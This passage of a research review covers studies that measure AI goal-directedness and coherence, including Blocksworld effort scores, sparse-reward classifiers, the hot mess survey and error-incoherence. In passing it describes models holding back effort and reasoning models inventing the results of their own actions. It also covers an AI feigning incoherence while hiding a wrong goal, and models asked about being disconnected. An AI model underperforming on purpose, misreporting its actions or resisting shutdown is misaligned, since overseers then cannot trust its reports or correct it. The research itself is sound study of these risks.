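The researchers then worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the map is at best an approximation of whatever guides the model's moves.

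Decoders could also recover some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, one decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, another decoder predicted all of its next five moves correctly 7% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing.

In another test, they placed a key in a grid with no locked door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games. An observer who measured only how well the goal square predicted the model's moves would have treated this tendency to move towards the key as noise.

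Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals can settle what its goals are. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against reading goals from a network's activity, because networks that do the same job can have very different weights. However, the decoder for GPT-OSS-20B recovered the model's information about the grid and what the model was about to do, not its goal, which the researchers had supplied in the prompt.

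The researchers also didn't show that the decoded map guides the model's moves. When they altered the internal activity in a single layer, at the points where they had read the map, the moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. A convincing test would change the goal's location only on the internal map and check whether the model goes to the new location.

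## Measuring goal-directedness by simple goals and by use of ability

MEG gives a clumsy agent a lower score than a skilled one with the same goal, so it partly measures skill. Two other proposals are meant to separate goals from skill. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy would suit many simple goals, without testing it on any particular task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate a language model's ability and then measure how much of it the model uses.

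### Policies that suit simple goals

Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give points for only a few states or moves.

Every policy fits some reward function, so the definition would be trivial if it weren't restricted to sparse functions. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), who introduced the method in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, because a function that rewards only a few moves has a short description.

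The earlier world with states A, B and C has nine possible moves, counting staying put, and 27 policies. Suppose that only one move earns a point each time the agent makes it, and that early points are worth slightly more than late ones. If that move is staying at C, the best policy is to go straight to C and stay there. If it is the move from A to B, the best policy is to shuttle between A and B. Each of the nine moves leads to a different best policy, so only nine of the 27 policies are best for a goal of this kind. Going round in a circle is not one of them, because it can be the best policy only if at least two moves earn points.

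The score compares two ways of generating a policy. If we pick one of the 27 at random, each has a probability of 1/27. If we pick a sparse reward function at random and work out its best policy, each of the nine has a probability of 1/9. The score is the ratio:

G(π) = P(π | random sparse reward function) / P(π | random policy).

Going to C and staying there scores (1/9) / (1/27) = 3, and going round in a circle scores 0. A score of 1 means the policy is no evidence either way.

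Rewarding a single move is too strict in practice, because most policies then score zero. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore also draw the number of rewarded moves at random. The full method accepts policies that are slightly worse than the best one, since no real agent is perfect.

### Training a classifier

Nobody can calculate the ratio directly for a world of any size. With ten states and four actions there are about a million policies, and with 500 states and six actions there are about 10<sup>389</sup>. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two kinds of policy apart:

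1. Generate thousands of small worlds.
2. In half of them, draw a sparse reward function and calculate the best policy for it.
3. In the other half, choose a policy at random.
4. Train the classifier to predict which half a policy came from, without showing it the rewards.
5. If the classifier gives a probability of *c* that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is *c* / (1 − *c*).

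In the three-state world, a perfect classifier would give *c* = 3/4 for going to C and staying there, because 1/9 is three-quarters of 1/9 + 1/27. The score is then 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, as before.

Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stopped in one state, followed by how many other states the agent could reach from those it visited. Policies that came from reward functions tended to stop less often and keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that the measure is connected to seeking power, but a robot that wandered aimlessly would also rarely stop.

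In these worlds, the classifier couldn't distinguish policies for sparse reward functions from policies for functions that rewarded or penalised every move, so the part of the definition meant to pick out simple goals had almost no effect. The result also depends on the world. When each action led to a random mixture of destinations, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that no policy was best for more than about three of them. Picking policies at random would give much the same counts, so every policy in such a world scores about 1.

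They then used a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifier learned from policies trained with rewards in about 1% of states (sparse) and policies trained with rewards in every state (dense). It firmly grouped policies trained on the actual game, where the main reward is 20 points for a delivery, with the dense-reward policies. *Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies*, an earlier post on the same project, reports the opposite for similar policies. There the sparse examples had rewards only in final states. The rating also began to fall once the taxi policy had trained for more than about 10,000 rounds. The classifier's result therefore depended on the examples it had learned from and on how long the taxi policy had trained.

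In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops. This should have lowered its rating, but the rating hardly changed. They concluded that the classifier was probably measuring something else, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was.

They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model. They trained some copies on maths problems by scoring the model's prediction of every token (a word or part of a word), and others by scoring only one random token in each text. A classifier could distinguish the two groups from their internal activity, even when the copies had learned from a different set of problems. But on average, a random token gives the same training signal as the whole text, with more noise, so both kinds of training push the model towards the same objective. The classifier therefore more likely detected how much feedback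 each copy had received than how simple its goal was.

Even if the classifier worked perfectly, the measure would only partly separate goals from skill. The experimenter doesn't choose the task, but a policy still has to be nearly the best one for some task to score well. A driver who is trying to reach the passenger but keeps missing the turning looks much like one who drives at random. The surgeon with many projects would also score low, because a reward function covering all of them would not be very sparse.

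### Using the ability one has

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They give the model a task and compare three averages: the result it achieves, the result of acting at random, and the result it could achieve by using its abilities fully. The score is

GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>able</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>).

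A model that performs at chance scores 0, and one that performs as well as its abilities allow scores 1. If it performs worse than chance, the score is negative.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose there are five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. On average, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. The other numbers in this table are invented.

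| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tower | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Tower it is able to build | 16.0 cm | 17.5 cm |
| Tower it builds | 15.9 cm | 16.5 cm |
| GD | 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9 | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 |

The strong model builds the taller tower, and any benchmark would rank it first. But it achieves only 60% of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow, while the weak model achieves 90%. In this sense, goal-directedness is different from intelligence, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A short program that measured each block once and stacked the two with the highest readings would score about 1, because it would be using all the ability it has.

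### Towers of blocks

The experiments take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
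|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Work out such a division and build it, despite random disturbances and irrelevant text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
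| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model is able to achieve by simulation. For the two-block tower, the steps are:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its error. Repeat this many times.
2. Take the true heights from a run of the full task and add one of the recorded errors, drawn at random, to each.
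3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the average.

For example, suppose three blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.2 cm tall, and the errors drawn are −0.1, −0.4 and +0.2. The blocks then look 8.9, 8.1 and 8.4 cm tall. A model with those errors would stack the first and third, which gives 17.2 cm instead of 17.5.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now far behind the leading ones. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. Most of the eight models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were small enough to be due to chance.

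Many of the losses came from careless measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built the wrong towers without taking any more.

A model can take fewer readings without being slack. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once and then took three more readings of the two that looked tallest. It found the right tower without measuring the short blocks again. Taking fewer readings does not itself lower the GD score, which depends only on the tower.

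GPT-4 and GPT-4o are real examples of the strong model in the table. They were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so they got lower scores. No model was perfect at Plan and Execute, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

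The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test of persistence in which a tower of up to 15 blocks fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The agreement between the four main tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks share a setting and several of the ability estimates, so an error in one estimate affects more than one score. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

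### Encouragement and discouragement

If a model is holding back, encouragement might help. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers were well below what its abilities should have allowed.

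In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of prompts on five models, none newer than those used in Blocksworld. Telling a model that its task was meaningless or futile reliably made its work shorter and worse, as judged by another language model. Prompts meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped only some models.

The negative prompts are hard to interpret. One told the model there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. A model that then does less may be following the user's wishes. Nahum and colleagues also asked models how motivated they were, and the answers correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41. But models reported more motivation for tasks they said they could do, so part of the correlation may come from ability. Unlike Everitt and colleagues, Nahum and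 colleagues did not estimate ability separately.

### When the estimate of ability is wrong

A GD score is accurate only if the estimate of what the model could have done is accurate. If the ability tests had put the strong model's best tower at 16.2 cm instead of 17.5, its actual tower of 16.5 cm would have scored 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. Everitt and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign that they have misjudged the model's abilities. Smaller mistakes are harder to spot. An estimate of 16.5 cm would have given the strong model a perfect score of 1, which would not have revealed the error.

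The ability tests will probably underestimate a model's ability if the model also holds back during them. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked only for the height of one block, it took three readings, averaged them and stopped, although it could have taken as many as it liked. Everitt and colleagues use this exercise to test ability, but they also use the number of readings as a separate sign of goal-directedness. A model that makes little effort in the exercise will seem less able, which will raise its GD score. They therefore have to assume that short exercises demand less goal-directedness than long tasks.

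The estimate can also be too high. A program that answers "7.5 cm" for every block can't tell tall blocks from short ones, but its answers are off by only 1.25 cm on average. The simulation adds these errors to the true heights at random, so it assigns the program some ability to pick out tall blocks. The program's lack of ability would then be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness.

A model might also score low because it has difficulty combining skills. *STaD* (2026), which broke benchmark problems into steps for six models, found that some could do every step in isolation but failed to apply the same knowledge in context. Everitt and colleagues checked for two versions of this problem. In their records, the models nearly always had the right general plan, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. To test whether long conversations caused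 the low scores, they also led the Gemini models through the exercises one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain most of the loss. But organising a task is itself a skill, and this test can't separate a lack of that skill from a lack of effort. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should take more readings is better evidence of holding back, because the model had identified the right step and then skipped it.

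Work on newer models hasn't resolved this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does not calculate a GD score, but it tests GPT-OSS-20B on a task that requires fetching a key, unlocking a door and then reaching the goal. The model succeeded in all 100 runs, and at least 98.6% of its moves were optimal at each stage, so it had no trouble combining these steps. On plain grids, its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest to 78.7% on the largest. Without a separate estimate of ability, we can't tell whether large grids are too hard for the model or it tries less on them.

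### Goals the experimenter did not set

GD measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Companies may also have trained the model to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing a different goal very effectively. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare models to people and animals, which always weigh a task against saving energy. Several models got full scores on Cognitive Effort and lower scores on other tasks, so a single task can make a model look more goal-directed than it is. The score therefore also depends on which tasks the observer chooses, and Rajcic and Søgaard object to this kind of dependence.

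The score can't be applied when a system chooses its own goals, because there is no set task to score. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and pursued different goals from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. If an experimenter had set that one solution as the task, a model that kept repeating it would have scored higher than a person who moved on to something else.

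## The 2023 survey that ranked entities by intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein asked a group of scientists to rank the entities by judgement alone, because there is no task that an ant, a charity and an image classifier could all attempt. Everitt and colleagues were comparing language models, so they could use the same block-stacking tasks for all of them.

Sohl-Dickstein was testing what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, the idea that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. ("Hot mess" is American slang for someone in obvious disarray.) People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When a language model misbehaves, it is often because a small detail of the wording or the random seed has changed its answer, and rarely because it is pursuing some other clear goal. More generally,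 acting only in pursuit of one goal severely restricts behaviour, and he expected this restriction to be harder to satisfy in more intelligent systems because they are more complex.

### Fourteen scientists and sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists, one each of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations, with 60 entries in all. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked by intelligence.)

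Sohl-Dickstein told the intelligence raters to judge an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity uses it. This departs from Legg and Hutter's definition, under which an agent that constantly undoes its own work scores low because it achieves little. In the survey, the same agent could rank high for intelligence and low for coherence. The instruction therefore made the result he expected more likely, though it didn't guarantee it.

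The coherence raters answered a single question that he phrased in three ways:

- How well can the entity's behaviour be explained as an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function"?
- How well does its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals?
- How far is it from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them. He asked each participant about only intelligence or only coherence, so that nobody could adjust one ranking to suit the other.

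### What the rankings showed

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's ranks and plotted intelligence against coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. He reports the same trend for people, but that is doubtful. The scientist who listed the people was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid, so the list includes only people of about average intelligence or above, and one reader who looked at the people separately saw little sign of the trend.

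The raters also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same rated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests evolution may be the reason, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it. But comparisons across groups are unreliable. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every person, because organisations consist of people and the rater knew no other way to compare them. By another reader's count, only two of the five intelligence raters ranked the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree.

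The intelligence raters still produced similar rankings, but the coherence raters often disagreed widely. The trend was larger than the standard errors, so Sohl-Dickstein thinks it holds despite the disagreement, but he suspects that the raters understood the question differently. Averaging their rankings can't correct for that. If the list had included the surgeon who restores boats, plays in a quartet and fights the council, three raters might have ranked the surgeon near the top, as someone who rarely undoes their own work, and three near the bottom, as someone with too many goals. The average would be a middling rank that no rater would have given.

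The way people compiled the lists could also have produced part of the trend. Imagine 100 organisations, of which 25 are both intelligent and coherent, 25 only intelligent, 25 only coherent, and 25 neither. The two qualities are unrelated in this group. But if an organisation needs at least one of them to become well known, someone listing organisations from memory will draw on only 75. Among those, all 25 of the incoherent ones are intelligent, compared with half of the 50 coherent ones, so intelligence and coherence seem to conflict. This problem is plausible for organisations and perhaps for famous people, but not for ants and oak trees.

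### From the rankings to AI risk

If the trend continued in machines more intelligent than people, their failures would not add up to the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that people should worry less about AI destroying humanity in that way, although he still expects accidents and wants more research on preventing them. He adds that incoherence is unlikely to come as a surprise. A coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal and human interests diverged, whereas an incoherent one would misbehave visibly throughout its development. (This assumes that the coherent AI wouldn't pretend to be a mess.)

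He calls the survey a pilot and gives several reasons for caution. One is that observers may mistake clever behaviour for incoherent behaviour. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what a crow does. The model of the animal in winter shows how this can happen, since its choices look circular to anyone who doesn't know which feeding patches will be available later.

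The relation may also reverse at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent agent might examine its own behaviour and make it more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching for this, and would take it as a warning if AI systems started becoming more coherent as they became more intelligent.

### Ability multiplied by coherence

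An agent can also become less coherent and still get better at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula is

effective ability = ability × coherence,

where coherence is the fraction of its ability that the agent applies in a coherent way.

| | Ability | Coherence | Effective ability | Ability not applied coherently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent agent | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| More intelligent agent | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

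The more intelligent agent is much less coherent but more than five times as effective. Its coherence would have to fall below 0.09 for the other agent to be more effective. It also has 50 times as much misapplied ability, so it could cause bigger accidents as well as achieve more of its aims.

Likewise, in the two-block tower example, the strong model used a smaller share of its ability than the weak one but still built the taller tower.

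The survey can't show whether effective ability rises or falls with intelligence, because ranks don't measure how far apart the entities are. An entity ranked ten places higher for intelligence could be slightly or a thousand times more able. Sohl-Dickstein recommends measuring effective ability by experiment.

Some readers used the formula to defend the argument he was criticising. If "intelligence" in that argument means effective ability, the argument no longer needs a separate assumption about coherence. AI companies also have a reason to select for effective ability, since customers pay for finished work and would switch to a rival if a brilliant model kept undermining itself. Companies will therefore probably build more effective systems, but this doesn't show that those systems will have one overriding goal, because a model can finish each customer's task without having a goal beyond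 it.

### What the coherence raters may have judged

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post criticising later work on the theory, pointed out that the coherence question combines at least two properties. One is having a single utility function or a consistent set of goals, which suggests something that wants one definite thing. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The other is the absence of self-undermining behaviour, in which parts of an agent work against each other, as when a person keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it. An agent with many unrelated goals fits no simple utility function but need not undermine any of them, so the survey's trend may show only that intelligent agents want more things.

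Simple entities may also seem coherent because they can do so little. A person can leave a window open while the heating is on, but a thermostat can't make that mistake because it can't open windows. More options improve an agent's best possible result, but they also give it more ways to fall short of that result.

An oak tree seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. But in a box with a lever that released water, the oak would die without water, whereas a rat would probably learn to press the lever. The rat's behaviour is harder to summarise, but it is better evidence of a goal because the rat finds a new way to get water when its circumstances change. A survey question about how well a utility function explains *usual* behaviour would not capture this difference.

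### Harm without coherence

Other critics accept the trend but deny that it is reassuring. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this objection in a parody in which amoebas conduct the survey. They find that more intelligent creatures are less coherent and conclude that humans pose no threat to them. Humans then kill them in huge numbers with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation. A reader of Jakub Kraus's summary of the survey, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, likewise observed that humans sabotage themselves but still control the fate of gorillas and trees.

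Kraus makes a similar point about power. The raters put the US Congress among the least coherent organisations. Kraus argues that if Congress could suddenly achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still take useful intermediate steps such as gathering resources. An agent needs some coherence to do this, but no more than people have.

These objections show that an incoherent agent can be very dangerous if it is powerful enough. Sohl-Dickstein didn't deny that, since he expected industrial accidents. His claim was about the kind of harm, and the amoebas' deaths are closer to accidents than to a campaign against them. But as Gwern noted, Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion that people should worry less depends on whether coherence falls fast enough to offset the growth in power, and the survey doesn't show whether it does.

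In a 2026 reply to critics of the later work, Sohl-Dickstein said he expected measurements to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He pointed out that trends in the training losses of small models often extrapolate reliably to much larger ones. This is a good argument for experiments on AI models, but it gives little support to the survey, which recorded the opinions of 11 people.

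### Relative and absolute coherence

A participant in the 2026 discussion proposed separate names for two meanings of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the system can coordinate at all.

For example, two violinists who play perfectly in time have complete relative coherence. If only 60 players in an orchestra of 80 are in time, relative coherence is lower, but the orchestra coordinates 30 times as many players and can perform a symphony. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, relative coherence is roughly the fraction, and absolute coherence is closer to the product.

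The participant thought that relative coherence often falls as ability grows. Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably fit together less well. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and directs them fairly well towards food and sleep, while an adult has thousands and coordinates many of them badly. Someone who crams a mathematics textbook can solve new problems but may not see how the new theorems relate to the old ones.

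| | Thermostat | Surgeon with many projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fits one simple, fixed goal | Very well | Badly |
| Avoids undermining itself | Yes | Mostly |
| Relative coherence | About as high as possible | Moderate |
| Absolute coherence | Very low | High |

The surgeon's unrelated projects are not self-defeating, because restoring boats doesn't undo operations. They would be if late rehearsals left the surgeon too tired to operate safely. Relative coherence is moderate because a better calendar would probably free several evenings a month. Absolute coherence is high because a single operation requires the surgeon to coordinate a team, dozens of instruments and weeks of care.

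The surgeon may also be right not to reorganise the calendar, because doing so takes time and an able person can often get more done by working around a scheduling clash than by removing it. Low relative coherence can therefore be a sensible choice for a capable agent, although an agent with very long-term plans has more reason to get organised first.

Absolute coherence is so close to ability that it will almost inevitably rise with intelligence. Whether relative coherence falls is an empirical question, but none of the survey's questions addressed this directly.

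### Measures that don't depend on opinion

Sohl-Dickstein suggested improving the survey by giving different groups of raters different definitions of coherence, to see whether the trend depends on the wording. He also suggested asking raters to compare pairs, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is more intelligent, and calculating scores from their answers. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two entities' scores would predict the share of raters who would choose each one.

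He would prefer to replace opinions with measurements. For intelligence, he suggested IQ in people, brain size relative to body size in animals, and the number of parameters or amount of training computation in AI models. For the coherence of organisms and organisations, he suggested finding a limiting resource, such as food, water, money or staff time, and measuring the share used for activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction or to the organisation's mission. A higher share would mean less coherence.

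Suppose a charity has 40 staff, of whom 24 deliver meals, 8 raise funds and 8 work on projects unrelated to meals. Its incoherence is 8/40 = 0.2 if fundraising counts as part of the mission, and 16/40 = 0.4 if it doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this problem and asks whether an animal's play or courtship displays should count as waste. The measure also requires the observer to know the goal. If the goal is taken to be survival and reproduction, the surgeon's evenings with the quartet count as incoherence, because they contribute nothing obvious to either.

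No study of the hot mess theory appears to have measured this share for any organism or organisation. For AI models, Sohl-Dickstein proposed testing whether performance holds up under small changes to the task or the random seed. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, did something close to that by giving models the same tasks many times and measuring how much of their error changed between attempts. They also reprinted the survey with its coherence ranks reversed and labelled the result "error-incoherence", although none of the raters had judged whether an entity repeats its errors.

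## Whether a model's errors repeat: bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model that fails a question may give the same wrong answer on every attempt or a different answer each time. Hägele and colleagues measured which of these happens. They link consistent failures to a system that pursues the wrong goal, and inconsistent ones to industrial accidents. They hope the balance between the two will indicate which kind of failure to expect from more capable models.

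### Splitting the error

A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. It may always show 2 kg too much, or it may be right on average but vary by a kilo or two each time someone steps on it. In statistics, bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the part that changes. To estimate them for a machine learning method, researchers usually train the same kind of model many times and compare the results. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one trained model the same question many times. The attempts differ only in the randomness used to generate the answer and, on some tasks, in the sample questions in the prompt.

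Suppose the question is multiple-choice. Write an answer as a list with one number per option, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Let *y* be the right answer, *f* the model's answer on one attempt, and *m* the average of *f* over all attempts. Then

E‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *m*‖² + E‖*f* − *m*‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences and E averages over attempts. In words, total error = bias² + variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and approaches 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

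Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, 60% of the time and otherwise always answers B. If we leave out the options it never picks, the right answer is (1, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.6, 0.4). The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Attempts that give A are at a squared distance of 0.32 from the average, and attempts that give B are at 0.72, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. Error-incoherence is 0.48 / (0.32 + 0.48) = 0.6.

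| Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

The last column matches the first because the ratio of variance to total error equals *p*, the probability that the model is right. The squared bias is 2(1 − *p*)² and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which add up to a total error of 2(1 − *p*). The more accurate model therefore scores as more incoherent, although both models make the same mistake whenever they make one.

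A model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5, well below the 0.90 of the model that is right 90% of the time. Whether the wrong answers agree makes little difference. If the 90% model spread its errors evenly over three wrong options instead of all on one, its score would rise only to 0.93.

For their main results, Hägele and colleagues replace squared distance with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They report similar patterns with both. On a single question, error-incoherence rises even more steeply with accuracy when measured with cross-entropy. A model that answers with one letter gives the other options a probability of zero, whose negative logarithm is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace the zero with a number close to 10<sup>−12</sup>. The model that switches between A and B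 then scores 0.67 if it is right 40% of the time and over 0.99 if it is right 60% of the time.

The leading models were asked for a probability for each option instead of a letter, which changes what counts as variance. Suppose the correct answer is A. A model that reports 60% for A and 40% for B on every attempt has a squared bias of 0.32 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that instead picks a single letter at random, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, scores 0.6.

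### What changes with many questions

These calculations cover one question at a time. For a whole benchmark, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on all the questions and divide it by the sum of the errors. If each question has one tempting wrong answer and the model's error rate on question *i* is *e*<sub>i</sub>, the squared-error version becomes

error-incoherence = 1 − Σ *e*<sub>i</sub>² / Σ *e*<sub>i</sub>.

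Two models with the same overall accuracy can have different error-incoherence scores. A model that is wrong 20% of the time on each of ten questions has an error-incoherence of 0.8, while one that is always wrong on two of them and always right on the other eight has an error-incoherence of 0.

The score can therefore rise or fall as a model improves. Suppose a model always fails two of ten questions, gets each of another four right half the time, and always gets the remaining four right.

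| | Overall error rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 0.25 |
| Masters the four uncertain questions | 20% | 0 |
| Gets the two hopeless questions right half the time | 30% | 0.5 |

The score falls when the model finishes learning something and rises when it starts learning something new, although both changes make the model better.

Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer key contains no mistakes. If the key is wrong on a question, an excellent model will give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong, which adds to its measured bias.

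### Longer reasoning

The leading models Hägele and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They note that these were frontier models in the summer of 2025. All are now far behind the best. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they used ten different sets of sample questions and made three attempts with each.

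| Task | What the model does | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers science and general academic questions | Distance from the right answer |
| SWE-bench | Repairs real software, 500 tasks | Which of the software's tests its repair passes |
| Safety questions | Chooses what it would do if, for example, people wanted to disconnect it | Distance from the answer the researchers consider safe |
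| The same, without options | Answers in its own words | Spread of the answers' meanings, with no measure of bias |

On SWE-bench, if the repaired software passes a test in a share *p* of attempts, the ratio for that test is again *p*. The open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were.

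When repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this question because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical. But on this question, an observer could not have inferred from a single answer whether the model had a settled wish to survive.

Their most consistent result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. They sorted questions into equal groups by the model's average reasoning length or, on SWE-bench, by its number of actions. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the relation was nearly the same at every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

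One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the result trivial, because models reason longer about harder questions and harder questions produce more random mistakes. It isn't quite trivial, because on a single question with one tempting wrong answer, more errors mean a *lower* ratio. But the trend could still appear without any effect of reasoning if a group of easy questions gets most of its errors from a few that the model always fails, while a group of hard ones contains many that the model sometimes gets right. The data are public, so anyone could check this by comparing error rates question by question.

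Hägele and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain this difference. Many questions may have short plausible arguments for only one or two of the options, but long plausible arguments for more of them. Answers from the longer attempts would then vary more, whoever was answering.

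Another experiment makes it unlikely that long reasoning itself causes the scatter. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A long attempt within a fixed budget is probably a sign that the model is unsure, whereas a quick answer, right or wrong, is probably one it would give again. The researchers suspected that larger budgets help models catch their own errors, so they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The results were unclear, because the count was unrelated to error-incoherence on GPQA but rose with it on MMLU.

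### Larger models

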